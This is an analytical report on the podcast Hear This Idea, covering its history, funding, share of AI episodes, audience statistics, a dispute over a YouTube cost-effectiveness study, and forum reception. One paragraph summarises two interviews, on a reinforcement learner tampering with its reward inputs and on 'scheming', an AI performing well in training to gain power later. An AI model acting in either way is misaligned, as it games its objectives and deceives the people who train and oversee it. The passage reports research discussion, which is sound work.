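# Hear This Idea: its audience, reception and place among podcasts on effective altruism and AI risk

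## The podcast and the shows it is compared with

Hear This Idea is a long-form interview podcast that Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti started in December 2019, while both were undergraduates at the University of Cambridge. By November 2025 it had reached 84 numbered episodes. Most guests are academics, and others come from research groups and charities close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Subjects include the Industrial Revolution, fish farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. The 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP and the Future of Life Institute Podcast overlap with it enough to make comparison useful.

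### From Cambridge academics to effective altruism

In their launch statement for *Hear This Idea*, Moorhouse and Righetti promised new thinking "from the University of Cambridge and beyond". They wrote that their university was full of academics with fascinating things to say, and that this work deserved an audience outside the lecture hall. Guests would come mainly from philosophy and the social sciences because the hosts were studying those subjects. They also wanted an excuse to talk to interesting people for an hour.

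*Hear This Idea* probably launched in December 2019. Its entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, gives that month and cites an introduction of 2 December. In the show's feed, the file from which podcast apps fetch episodes, the introduction and the first four interviews are all dated 25 January 2020, with times less than five minutes apart. That looks like a batch upload, so a few of the episodes that the feed places in 2020 may be slightly older.

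The first guests fitted the launch statement closely. An economic historian at a Cambridge college talked about the Industrial Revolution, a doctoral student about right-wing populism and Christianity, and an economics undergraduate about his dissertation on gym membership. The hosts began covering effective altruism in the spring of 2020, interviewing the founder of a student giving campaign and then, in June, the co-director of the movement's Cambridge group, who explained its main ideas and the common criticisms. By December they were interviewing Peter Singer, the moral philosopher best known for his writing on animals and global poverty.

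After that, the local connection faded. The hosts recorded three interviews on climate and energy in May and June 2021, and four on biological risks between June and October 2022. Other episodes covered open borders, illusionism about consciousness, the falling cost of solar power and the UK's Future Generations Bill. Not all the guests sympathised with effective altruism. The economist Glen Weyl gave his impression of it and of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and argued that longtermism should generate more new ideas. In a bonus episode in March 2021, the hosts debated longtermism with the presenters of another podcast, Increments.

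The format has changed less than the guest list. Each episode is an interview, nearly always with one guest, and has its own page on the show's website. At first the page held an article with links and book recommendations, and in 2021 Moorhouse and Righetti stressed to listeners that it was not a transcript. In August 2022 they began to offer full transcripts in their notes as well. The interviews also grew longer, from a median of about 65 minutes in 2020 to above 95 minutes in every year since 2022. The longest numbered episode, on nuclear war, lasts three hours and 41 minutes.

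### Publishing record

The hosts released 17 to 20 numbered episodes a year for four years, then slowed sharply. The table shows the count for each year and the number of titles that mention AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning (a way of training a system by reward). The median lengths exclude 13 episodes that have no running time in the feed.

| Year | Numbered episodes | AI in the title | Median length |
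|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 0 | 65 min |
| 2021 | 19 | 1 | 88 min |
| 2022 | 18 | 0 | 109 min |
| 2023 | 17 | 5 | 107 min |
| 2024 | 8 | 3 | 110 min |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 100 min |

The slowdown started in 2024, when more than four months passed between the March and July episodes. Only two episodes came out in 2025. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, discussed the barriers to cyberweapons in episode 83, on 13 March. Episode 84, with the economist Dean Spears on population decline, came out on 1 November. In the notes for episode 84, Moorhouse and Righetti told listeners that they were back from a hiatus and still meant to post new episodes, but "less frequently from now".

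By May 2026, the show had gone more than six months without a new episode. Its feed held 90 items on 5 April (84 numbered episodes, the introduction and five bonus items), and My Podcast Data's *Hear This Idea* page listed the same total on 22 May. That page also gives the show's frequency as one episode every 24 days, but this is an average over the show's whole life and a poor guide to its present state.

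### Money and labour

According to Hear This Idea's website, the show is "an entirely personal project" with no connection to the hosts' employers. The hosts thank a producer, Jason Cotrebil, most of all, and also a transcriber. As of June 2026, the site still listed Righetti as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Moorhouse as a researcher at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. These entries look out of date. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and by March 2025 Moorhouse was publishing with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He has also presented Forethought's podcast, ForeCast. A second show and a research job could partly explain why Hear This Idea released so little in 2025, although the notes to episode 84 give no reason for the break.

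In the early months the hosts asked listeners to buy them a beer through an online tip jar. A larger sum came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects meant to support the effective altruism community. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), the fund's report on that grant round, records an award of $38,200. The grant paid Moorhouse and Righetti to run the podcast part-time for a year and covered other expenses, mainly an editor and trials of different kinds of advertising. That is roughly $2,100 for each of the 18 numbered episodes of 2022, a modest amount for an interview of nearly two hours with research, editing and a write-up. The request for tips disappeared from the episode notes in July 2022.

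The award is weak evidence of what the fund thought of the show. Daniel and colleagues put the round's acceptance rate at 71%, excluding applications that were withdrawn or that they rejected at first sight. The average grant was about $40,000, so Hear This Idea received a typical sum in a fairly generous round. The managers were also short of time and wrote less than in the previous report. They still assessed some grantees frankly, calling one organisation's record "decent but not amazing", but the entry for Hear This Idea only describes the podcast and the budget. In the same round, the fund gave $18,180 to start a German interview podcast on effective altruism, so it was not singling out Hear This Idea.

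A second EAIF grant, of $35,328, seems to have followed in January 2023. EA Funds, which runs the EAIF, lists a third grant, of $6,196.87, from the third quarter of 2024 among its "Featured grants with outstanding outcomes". That description is more favourable than anything in the 2021 report, though it appears on a page where the fund presents its own work to the public. If the 2023 figure is right, the three grants total a little under $80,000. The hosts later ran a small grant programme of their own, Amplify, for new podcasts and other media projects.

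The podcast's funder, hosts and guests belong to a small community. Michael Aird was a guest manager at the EAIF in the 2021 round, although a different manager, Chi Nguyen, evaluated the podcast's application. Aird appeared on the show in 2022 and 2023, and the hosts mentioned in their notes that they knew him from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Between January 2023 and December 2024, five episodes had a guest from Open Philanthropy, which had given the EAIF $500,000. Praise from inside effective altruism therefore often comes from people who know the hosts. These connections are not improper, and the hosts were open about them.

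### How much of the show is about AI

Nine of the 84 episode titles, or about 11%, mention AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning. The share rises to 14% if we include three episodes on related topics, two on semiconductors and one on digital consciousness with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. By this count, Hear This Idea is a general podcast with an interest in AI.

The average obscures a clear shift towards AI at the start of 2023. Only one of the first 58 episodes has AI in its title, a 2021 interview with the economist Phil Trammell on growth under transformative AI. In February 2023 Moorhouse and Righetti announced a run of AI episodes. They opened it by rebroadcasting an 80,000 Hours article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, because they did not think they could write a better introduction. The next episodes covered the history of the chip industry and the growth in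 computing power, then governance, with Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and then strategies for reducing the risk, with Aird. In June Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, discussed the reasons for doubting the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival.

Of the 26 episodes beginning with the first of those interviews, 11 (42%) are about AI or something close to it. The hosts also repeatedly raised AI with guests who had come to talk about something else. They asked Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an expert on bioweapons, what she thought of the worry that AI will help people build them. They discussed with Smeets what an AI system would have to do to change cyber conflict drastically, and with the philosopher Dan Williams whether AI will make people's beliefs more or less accurate. The notes to at least 17 of the 26 episodes list some question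 about AI. The other episodes cover subjects such as indoor air quality, malaria vaccines and the conservative legal movement in the United States.

Most of the AI interviews concern policy, economics or forecasting. Two examine in detail how a trained system might act against its designers' intentions. In June 2023 Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, spent two and a half hours discussing why an advanced reinforcement learner might tamper with the inputs that indicate how well it is doing. In March 2024 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy discussed scheming, his term for an AI performing well in training in order to gain power later.

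### The three comparison shows

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is the closest in form to Hear This Idea. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a non-profit that offers free research and advice to people who want to use their careers to tackle pressing global problems. The podcast has run since 2017, with Rob Wiblin and later Luisa Rodriguez as its main hosts, and consists largely of hours-long interviews, published with transcripts. It is for people who might change what they work on. Paid staff make it, which is the biggest practical difference from a side project. For years it covered much the same causes as Hear This Idea, but in March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and the podcast has moved in that direction.

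Hear This Idea and 80,000 Hours are not really competitors. Moorhouse and Righetti interviewed Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, in 2021 and one of its career advisers in 2022. With the second interview, they gave listeners a dedicated link for free coaching.

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is far narrower. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has presented the show since December 2020. A typical episode works through the assumptions and results of one paper or line of research, at a level that suits people who do such research or hope to. Neel Nanda's appearances on Hear This Idea and AXRP illustrate the difference. He went on Hear This Idea in April 2020, as a final-year mathematics student, to talk about planning and good habits. His 2023 AXRP episode was about mechanistic interpretability,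 the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs, and by then he was a leading figure in that field.

The Future of Life Institute Podcast belongs to a campaigning organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on giant AI experiments and which Grace discussed on Hear This Idea a few months later. Gus Docker hosts the podcast, which is meant for a wider audience than AXRP. Its recent interviews are mostly about AI safety, policy and forecasts, while earlier ones more often covered nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

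The four shows now release episodes at very different rates. In 2025, 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute each released several episodes in a typical month and Filan released roughly one, while Hear This Idea released two in the whole year. The shows' audiences are harder to compare than their output because the common measures can't be converted into one another. A download is a request for an episode's audio file and does not prove that anyone listened. A chart position is a show's rank in one app, for one country and category, on one day. Viewer-minutes, which are used for video, are views multiplied by the length of the video and by the average share of it that people watched.

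The shows' different mixes of subjects further limit the comparisons. Hear This Idea's whole catalogue is a reasonable match for The 80,000 Hours Podcast before that show turned towards AI. Only Hear This Idea's AI interviews, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, can be fairly compared with the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Hear This Idea overlaps with AXRP in only a few episodes, chiefly the Cohen and Carlsmith interviews, and a difference in total audience between those two shows would mostly reflect how many people want to hear about technical research.

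## Audience size: charts, downloads and viewing figures

Moorhouse and Righetti do not appear to have published a download or subscriber total for Hear This Idea. In *Advice for starting a podcast*, Moorhouse (2021) explained how they arrange interviews, edit the audio, write the accompanying articles and promote episodes, but an abstract of the guide includes no audience figure. In July 2022 the hosts recorded a special to mark 50 episodes. According to its description on Chartable, a podcast directory, they talked about the show's origins, their mistakes, tips for other podcasters and whether they should argue with guests more. The description includes no audience figure, though they may have given one in the conversation. No figure has turned up in their forum comments either.

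The hosts probably know roughly how many people download the show. Podcast hosting services normally give owners a download count, and the hosts would have struggled to judge the advertising trials in their 2021 grant without one.

Podcast databases are a poor guide to the show's audience size. Rephonic, which sells podcast statistics to publicists and advertisers, offers its listener numbers for Hear This Idea only to paying customers. It collects data from the web and calls its demographic data "predictive", so its figures are outside estimates. Its free page lists the Dwarkesh Podcast, The Rest Is Politics and the latter's American spin-off as having a similar audience. The Dwarkesh Podcast is a plausible match for people interested in AI and economics, but the other two are so popular that some overlap with them is weak evidence of a similar audience.

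### Apple chart positions

Hear This Idea has appeared several times in Apple Podcasts' Social Sciences chart. The 2026 positions below come from My Podcast Data, and the 2025 positions come from an earlier, French-language version of its page.

| Country | Dates | Position on each day |
|---|---|---|
| France | 29 July to 3 August 2025 | 41, 49, 68, 74, 84, 98 |
| Britain | 29 July to 1 August 2025 | 69, 79, 90, 97 |
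| Britain | 25 to 28 April 2026 | 31, 59, 77, 99 |
| Britain | 15 and 16 May 2026 | 69, 79 |
| United States | 15 May 2026 | 90 |
| Britain | 20 to 22 May 2026 | 50, 78, 90 |

The show's ranking fell every day in each run with more than one day listed. Each version of the page lists only ten positions, so the July 2025 and April 2026 runs may have started earlier and higher. Neither version lists a recent Spotify ranking.

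All of these appearances fell in the long breaks between episodes in 2025 and 2026, so people must have been following the show or playing its back catalogue. A recommendation on another podcast or in a newsletter could have led them to it, but no public source identifies the cause.

Apple ranks shows by a mix of listening, follows and completion rate (how often people finish episodes). It keeps the exact formula secret and updates the charts throughout the day. Ratings, reviews and automatic downloads do not affect a show's rank. Apple says the charts do not reflect all-time listening and are "not a measure of the largest podcasts by listenership". According to Podnews, a trade publication, only activity inside the Apple Podcasts app counts, so playing Hear This Idea on Spotify does not affect its position.

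These rules make it fairly easy for a small show to enter a narrow category chart for a few days. In the Social Sciences chart, Hear This Idea competes only with other shows in that category and country. If the shows near the bottom each gain a handful of followers a day, a few dozen people following Hear This Idea in one afternoon might lift it past most of them. These numbers are illustrative, since Apple publishes no thresholds. But a person normally follows a show once, so such a burst ends after a day or two. A fall from 31st to 99th in three days is what one would expect from it. The French run may have needed even less activity, since fewer people there are likely to look for social science podcasts in English.

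The chart positions are decent evidence that people in at least three countries were still finding the podcast while it was releasing almost nothing, but they don't measure how many people did.

### What the comparison shows publish

80,000 Hours is much more open about its audience. 80,000 Hours (2025) gave yearly estimates for its podcast in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The subscriber figures combine Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube.

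| Year | Interviews | Hours of listening and watching | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 |

The 2024 total is equivalent to about 43 people listening day and night all year. As of June 2025, the annual rate was 560,000 hours. The podcast team's forum update *Changes to the 80k podcast* reported about 127,000 subscribers in late 2025. The most recent figure is from August 2026, when De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the interviews reach "tens of thousands of people", without giving a period or a method.

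Subscriber counts probably overstate the regular audience. The 2024 hours work out to about 3.8 per subscriber for the whole year, which is less than two long interviews, and some of those hours must come from people who never subscribed. One person can also subscribe on two platforms and be counted twice. The figure of 127,000 subscribers is therefore consistent with a reach of "tens of thousands" of people.

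80,000 Hours' growth also cost money that Hear This Idea never had. It spent about $3 million on marketing in 2024. Most of that was for the organisation as a whole, but the total is far more than all the grants Moorhouse and Righetti are known to have received for their show.

No audience figures have turned up from Filan for AXRP or from the Future of Life Institute for its podcast. Outsiders have estimated the institute's podcast viewing on YouTube as part of the most detailed public attempt to measure the audience for AI safety media, but how far to trust that attempt is disputed.

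### The viewer-minutes study

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 12 September 2025) compared YouTube channels by viewing time per dollar spent. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund, did most of the analysis. Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, wrote in its newsletter that the two wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds, which includes AI safety videos. They chose YouTube because its figures were the easiest to gather.

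Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Where creators sent him their own data, he used that instead. The full formula adds three weights for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1. The score goes up for viewers with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in their careers, and Abramovitch expected most values to lie between 1 and 10.
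- Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The reference point is an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known presenter of AI safety explainers. If you would give up four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the values of whoever is using the formula. It runs from −1, for the exact opposite of the message they want to spread, to 1.

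Only the first three terms measure an audience. The weights are judgements, and they can change the result a great deal. Abramovitch gave the YouTube channel of Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and documentaries about AI, a combined weight of 0.2. Trazzi used the same three factors and arrived at 2.7, which would raise the channel's score more than thirteenfold for the same audience. Abramovitch invited readers to use their own weights, so this disagreement does not invalidate the method, but it does make the adjusted scores unsuitable as a guide to audience size.

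The spreadsheet covered ten channels when the study came out, according to a list by Michael Dickens, one of the commenters. Of this report's four shows, it included only the Future of Life Institute Podcast, leaving out Hear This Idea, AXRP and The 80,000 Hours Podcast. It also included AI in Context, a separate video channel belonging to 80,000 Hours and launched in July 2025. The channel's first long video, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views by the time of the organisation's review, but these don't count towards the podcast's audience.

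Abramovitch and Chen concluded that well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and creators who earn money from their content were the most cost-effective. Long podcasts did worse, which would be discouraging for all four shows, but Abramovitch later called the point about video length "a very weak claim" because the sample was so small.

### The dispute over the estimates

Trazzi replied the next day with a list of corrections. The most serious concerned the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The spreadsheet listed it at 17 million views, but Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. Three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for around 12 million of those views. Trazzi added up the views in the podcast's own playlist and got about 1 million.

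Trazzi also thought that 33% was too optimistic an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch. On average, viewers watched about 40% of one of his better 12-minute videos, but 12% of his most viewed podcasts. His third objection was that some podcasts buy views through advertising. He argued that 50 likes is far fewer than one would expect on a video with 20,000 views if people had found it themselves.

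Abramovitch agreed that he had calculated the figures for the whole channel. He wrote that the institute had not yet sent him its data, and accepted that its figures had a wide margin of error. He had begun improving his estimates of how much of a video people watch, depending on its length, but stopped once creators started sending him actual numbers. He did not consider paid views a problem, because the costs include the money spent on them. He also denied making data errors, and said that creators generally wanted an analysis that gave them better numbers.

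Trazzi had a stake in the result because his own channels scored badly. His correction to the podcast's view count is still convincing, because anyone can check it by adding up the views on a public playlist, and Abramovitch conceded the main fact. On Dickens's calculation, the Future of Life Institute Podcast had about 35 views per dollar, close to the top of the list. With 1 million views and the same assumed cost of $500,000, it would have 2 views per dollar, and only one of the ten channels would be lower. The cost is a guess, so the second figure is also rough.

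The effect of the share watched is easy to work out for an imaginary podcast with 1 million views and episodes of exactly 60 minutes:

- at 33%, 1,000,000 × 60 × 0.33 = 19.8 million viewer-minutes, or 330,000 hours
- at 12%, 1,000,000 × 60 × 0.12 = 7.2 million viewer-minutes, or 120,000 hours

The first result is 2.75 times the second for the same number of views. The right share for the Future of Life Institute Podcast is unknown. Trazzi's 12% comes from one person's most popular interviews, which may have attracted an unusual number of casual viewers who soon left. Abramovitch's 33% came from conversations with creators, at least one of whom, Drew Spartz, makes 10- to 40-minute explainers rather than long interviews. The lower figure therefore seems the safer guess for a podcast. Neither total is comparable with the yearly hours that 80,000 Hours publishes, because those cover a single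 year and several platforms, while Trazzi's view count covers a whole playlist on one platform.

Other commenters asked whether minutes are the right thing to count. Jeff Kaufman wrote that he would probably rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, since a good speaker puts the most important things first. The formula gives the longer video a higher score, 240 million minutes to 200 million, if everyone watches to the end. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but said he would take 5 or 6 million viewers of the long video over 100 million of the short one. He argued that people seldom act on something they watched for a minute, and much more often act on something that held their attention for an hour or more.

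This disagreement matters especially for long interviews. The median episode of Hear This Idea in 2024 was 110 minutes long. A hundred people who finish an episode of that length spend 11,000 minutes listening, the same total time as 5,500 people watching a two-minute clip. Whether those two audiences are equally valuable depends on the show's purpose.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting what viewers do after watching. His main example was a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their political representatives about AI, which led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A joint video by two larger groups got 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believed, many fewer emails. Counting immediate actions would probably undervalue an interview show. Trazzi partly recognised this when he noted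 that some videos are only the first step in a career change that takes years.

### Listeners whom YouTube does not count

All these estimates leave out people who listen in a podcast app. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, shared his YouTube data with Abramovitch and suggested that he got more engagement from audio alone. Abramovitch replied that he planned to analyse podcasts next, but that the data were hard to get.

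Figures published by 80,000 Hours show how much of a podcast's audience YouTube figures can miss. In 2024, people spent about 75,000 hours with its podcast on YouTube, 20% of the total, and 300,000 hours elsewhere. By June 2025, after the team had started to prioritise video, YouTube's share was 64%, which still left more than a third of the time on other platforms. That was a record month, so the share may not be typical, and 80,000 Hours thought that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than the people who listen elsewhere.

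YouTube's share of a show's audience can therefore change completely within a year or so, and there is no standard way to estimate a total audience from YouTube views. Hear This Idea seems to reach people mainly through podcast apps. YouTube accounted for a fifth of 80,000 Hours' listening time in 2024, and the share is probably smaller for Hear This Idea, which puts less effort into video.

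## Reception by listeners and mentions on the EA Forum and LessWrong

Listeners have left few public comments on Hear This Idea, and nearly all are friendly. No star rating was found that shows how many people rated the show. The largest source of evidence is the show's tag on the EA Forum, which users add to posts about the show so that others can find them. The hosts wrote most of the tagged posts.

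### The EA Forum tag

In March 2026, the tag for Moorhouse and Righetti's show had 21 posts, with 46 comments in total. Moorhouse wrote 14 of the posts and Righetti four. The posts' karma, a score based on readers' votes, ranged from 5 to 48, with a median of 16. Some users' votes count for more than others', so karma is not a count of voters.

| Kind of post | Posts | Median karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
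| Hosts announcing episodes | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Hosts asking for questions to put to a guest | 6 | 16.5 | 25 |
| Essay by Moorhouse | 1 | 48 | 9 |
| Posts by guests | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Post by someone else | 1 | 21 | 0 |

Forum users were more willing to help with an interview than to discuss it afterwards. In June 2021 Righetti asked for questions to put to the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and the post got 31 karma and eight comments. Moorhouse's announcement of the finished interview that September got 5 karma, the lowest score under the tag, and no comments. The interview with Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours likewise got four comments beforehand and none when it came out. Seven of the 11 announcements have no comments. The post with the most karma is Moorhouse's essay on the risk from asteroids, which links to his personal website and is not an episode.

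Two posts come from guests. In January 2022, Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, a non-profit that works on feeding people after disasters, posted about his appearance. Righetti and Moorhouse released *Mike Hinge on feeding everyone in a disaster* (2022) almost three months later, so most of the votes were probably not a response to the interview. The other post, by a user called "jtm", links to an episode on pandemic preparedness. The user is almost certainly Joshua Teperowski Monrad, one of the episode's two guests, since the initials match.

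That leaves one post by someone with no apparent role in the show, a 2024 linkpost (a forum post that mainly points to something published elsewhere).

Fourteen of the 21 posts under the tag are from 2021, and the hosts' last one is from February 2022. The tag mainly covers a period of about 18 months when Moorhouse and Righetti regularly announced their work on the forum. None of the posts is about the AI interviews that began in 2023, so the tag doesn't show how forum users received those episodes.

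Users apply tags by hand and miss some relevant posts. In October 2022 Moorhouse announced Amplify, the hosts' grant programme, in a post that links to the podcast's website and has 100 karma. The post has the EA Forum's *Podcasts* tag but not the show's own tag, under which it would have had more than twice the karma of any other post. The show's tag also leaves out links to episodes inside other posts and in comments, which may be where most citations are. Karma doesn't measure listening, since readers can vote for an announcement without playing the episode or play it without voting.

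### The same count for the other shows

The table gives the equivalent figures for the three comparison shows. The AXRP and Future of Life Institute figures come from LessWrong, the main discussion site for the rationalist and AI-alignment communities.

| Show | Site and date | Posts | Median karma | Range | Comments | By hosts or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear This Idea | EA Forum, March 2026 | 21 | 16 | 5–48 | 46 | 18 |
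| 80,000 Hours Podcast | EA Forum, March 2026 | 104 | 17.5 | 2–195 | 303 | about 93 |
| AXRP | LessWrong, January 2026 | 61 | 22 | 9–72 | 152 | 60 |
| Future of Life Institute Podcast | LessWrong, May 2026 | 4 | 8 | 6–39 | 1 | unclear |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare because they come from the same site. The EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* tag has five times as many posts as Hear This Idea's, but the typical post does about equally well. 80,000 Hours' own account wrote 68 of the posts under its tag, mostly about episodes. These have a median karma of 13, the same as Moorhouse's announcements, and 42 have no comments.

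Requests for questions to ask guests also drew similar responses for the two podcasts. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours posted 17 in 2022 and 2023, with a median of 5 comments and 23 karma. The six from Hear This Idea had a median of 4.5 comments and 16.5 karma. Two of the six were for Peter Singer and Sachs, whose fame probably helped.

80,000 Hours almost certainly has a far larger audience than Hear This Idea, which two students ran as a side project. If announcements from 80,000 Hours get no more votes, then votes are a poor measure of how many people listen, though they may reflect standing within the community. In 2020 and 2021, forum users seem to have treated Hear This Idea as a normal part of the forum's output.

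The two shows differ more in what outsiders write about them. About nine posts under the 80,000 Hours tag come from people who are neither staff nor guests. One user's post picking the ten best of 200 episodes got 133 karma, and another user wrote summaries of the interviews. No outsider seems to have written a forum post ranking or summarising Hear This Idea's episodes.

AXRP's count is higher because Daniel Filan posts nearly every episode to LessWrong with a full transcript. Of the 61 posts under the site's *AXRP* tag, 56 are episodes. Filan wrote all but one of the 61 posts. In the other, a user named Ben Pace invited people to watch and discuss an interview about infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when its models of the world are incomplete. That post drew 45 comments, almost a third of the total for the tag.

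The Future of Life Institute's podcast has no tag of its own on LessWrong. The *Future of Life Institute* tag covers the whole organisation, and as of May 2026 only four of the 21 posts under it were about the institute's podcasts. The most popular of the four, with 39 karma, is an interview with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company.

Hear This Idea has no tag on LessWrong. In August 2026, LessWrong's index showed 66 posts for AXRP, 23 for the Future of Life Institute and 14 for 80,000 Hours, though the last two counts cover the whole organisations, not just their podcasts. The lack of a tag fits the show's subjects, since only a few of its episodes are about the technical side of AI. LessWrong users may still have linked to episodes.

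Karma scores on the two sites aren't directly comparable. Filan's February 2023 announcement of a shop and a Patreon page for AXRP got 12 karma on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum. A post about a Future of Life Institute series on hopeful futures with AI got 9 on LessWrong and 18 on the EA Forum.

### Independent uses of the episodes

The 2024 linkpost is Vasco Grilo's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Grilo reproduced the notes to the episode, in which Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, explains why states and terrorists have found biological weapons so hard to make. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Grilo added only a suggestion that readers might want to look at 80,000 Hours' article on preventing catastrophic pandemics "for balance", so he was using the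 interview as one side of a disagreement about how great the danger is. The post has 21 karma and no comments.

No other independent post built around an episode has turned up on either forum, though links within longer posts are hard to search for, so some citations may well be missing from this count. Outside the forums, Pablo Stafforini lists the Hinge interview in his online bibliography with an AI-generated abstract, but does not give his opinion of it.

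The Ouagrham-Gormley interview also received attention in two other places. In January 2024 the Schar School at George Mason University, where she teaches, publicised the episode with a summary of her argument. This attention came from outside effective altruism, but universities routinely promote their staff's media appearances, so it is hardly an independent judgement. The podcast app Goodpods, which ranks the podcast's episodes by its users' listens and likes, also lists the interview first. Goodpods doesn't show the counts, which could be a handful on a small app. Still, no other episode has left as many traces of its reception, plausibly because the difficulty of making bioweapons matters to people who have never heard of the hosts.

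Forum customs don't fully explain the shortage of independent posts, since EA Forum users do share interviews from shows they have no connection with. Stefan Schubert's link to Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, got 110 karma in June 2023. In April 2025 another user posted a summary, itself a 26-minute read, of an Epoch AI podcast about when advanced AI might arrive. Hear This Idea's 2023 interviews also dealt with AI when interest in it was high, but no comparable post about them has turned up.

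The transcripts may make Hear This Idea harder to cite. On the page for the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the hosts warn that the model behind the transcript "sometimes hallucinates entire sentences", and they ask people to check the audio of the two-hour interview before quoting the guest.

### Reviews and comments from listeners

Chartable reproduces three enthusiastic reviews from Apple Podcasts. In October 2020, a British listener called an interview with the philosopher Simon Beard "smart, quick, energetic, super understandable". A second reviewer, in May 2021, recommended the philosophy episodes and one with the economist Diane Coyle, and praised the guests for explaining their work accessibly. This reviewer was confident that the episodes on other subjects were just as good, which suggests they hadn't heard many of them. In August 2022, a German listener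 wrote that he listened to every episode and liked the long conversations, the choice of guests and topics, and the hosts' interview style.

Three reviews over about two years are too few to show what the average listener thinks, and the reviewers were self-selected. Someone who dislikes an interview podcast usually stops listening without leaving a review. In many of their episode notes, Moorhouse and Righetti ask for "an honest review" and describe it as the best free way to support the show. People who want to support a podcast are the most likely to respond to such a request.

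The few forum comments are also warm. Moorhouse, who posts as finm, shared the hosts' three episodes on climate and energy in September 2021. One reader had enjoyed all three and said they gave "a crisper picture" of what the Clean Air Task Force does. Several charity evaluators had recommended the organisation, whose director was one of the guests. A second reader had started with the director's interview and planned to go on to others. These comments are more informative than general praise because they identify something a listener learned that could affect where they donate.

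The hosts have also collected opinions privately, through a quick feedback form and a longer one on Hear This Idea's website, and a feedback link for each episode. The longer form takes 5 to 15 minutes, and people who complete it can stay anonymous and choose a free book. The book gives listeners with mild or mixed views a reason to answer, so the replies might be less one-sided than the reviews. Moorhouse and Righetti do not appear to have published any results.

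### Recommended-podcast lists

Hear This Idea's most prominent recommendation is on the effective altruism movement's main website, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. As of September 2026, the site's *Resources* page lists eight podcasts, including Hear This Idea, Vox's Future Perfect, Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking and the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The list includes an introductory series from 80,000 Hours instead of its main show and omits AXRP, as one would expect from a list for newcomers.

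The listing is an endorsement, since the page offers only eight choices to people who want to learn about effective altruism. It is weaker evidence about the show's recent work. The list also includes Replacing Guilt, an audio version of a set of essays by Nate Soares, so a podcast apparently doesn't need to release new episodes to stay on it. Like the repeated grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, the listing is a sign of approval from inside the movement.

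*A list of EA-related podcasts* (Allcock, 2019), a forum post with 106 karma and 51 comments, shows how Hear This Idea first became known there. Allcock put the 80,000 Hours and Future of Life Institute podcasts in the main list. The post is dated 27 November 2019, too early to include Hear This Idea, which launched shortly afterwards, or AXRP, which launched a year later. Other users later added both in the comments.

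The person who added Hear This Idea to Allcock's list had read Moorhouse's first announcement of the podcast on the forum, in July 2020. Moorhouse had apologised in case the post seemed like self-promotion. The reader replied that there was nothing wrong with that, and that they would probably never have heard of the podcast otherwise. They were cautious in their comment on Allcock's list, saying only that they recognised the names of a few guests from effective altruism.

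Self-promotion and outside recognition are therefore hard to separate by counting authors alone. The hosts' posts may have led to recommendations that don't appear under the tag. The forum's editors also gave the show its own entry in the site's encyclopedia, which lists only four shows as related entries for podcasts: Hear This Idea, The 80,000 Hours Podcast, Sam Harris's Making Sense and Julia Galef's Rationally Speaking.

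### Criticism of the interviewing

No negative review of Hear This Idea has turned up. The clearest criticism comes from the hosts, who asked in their 50-episode special whether they should argue with guests more.

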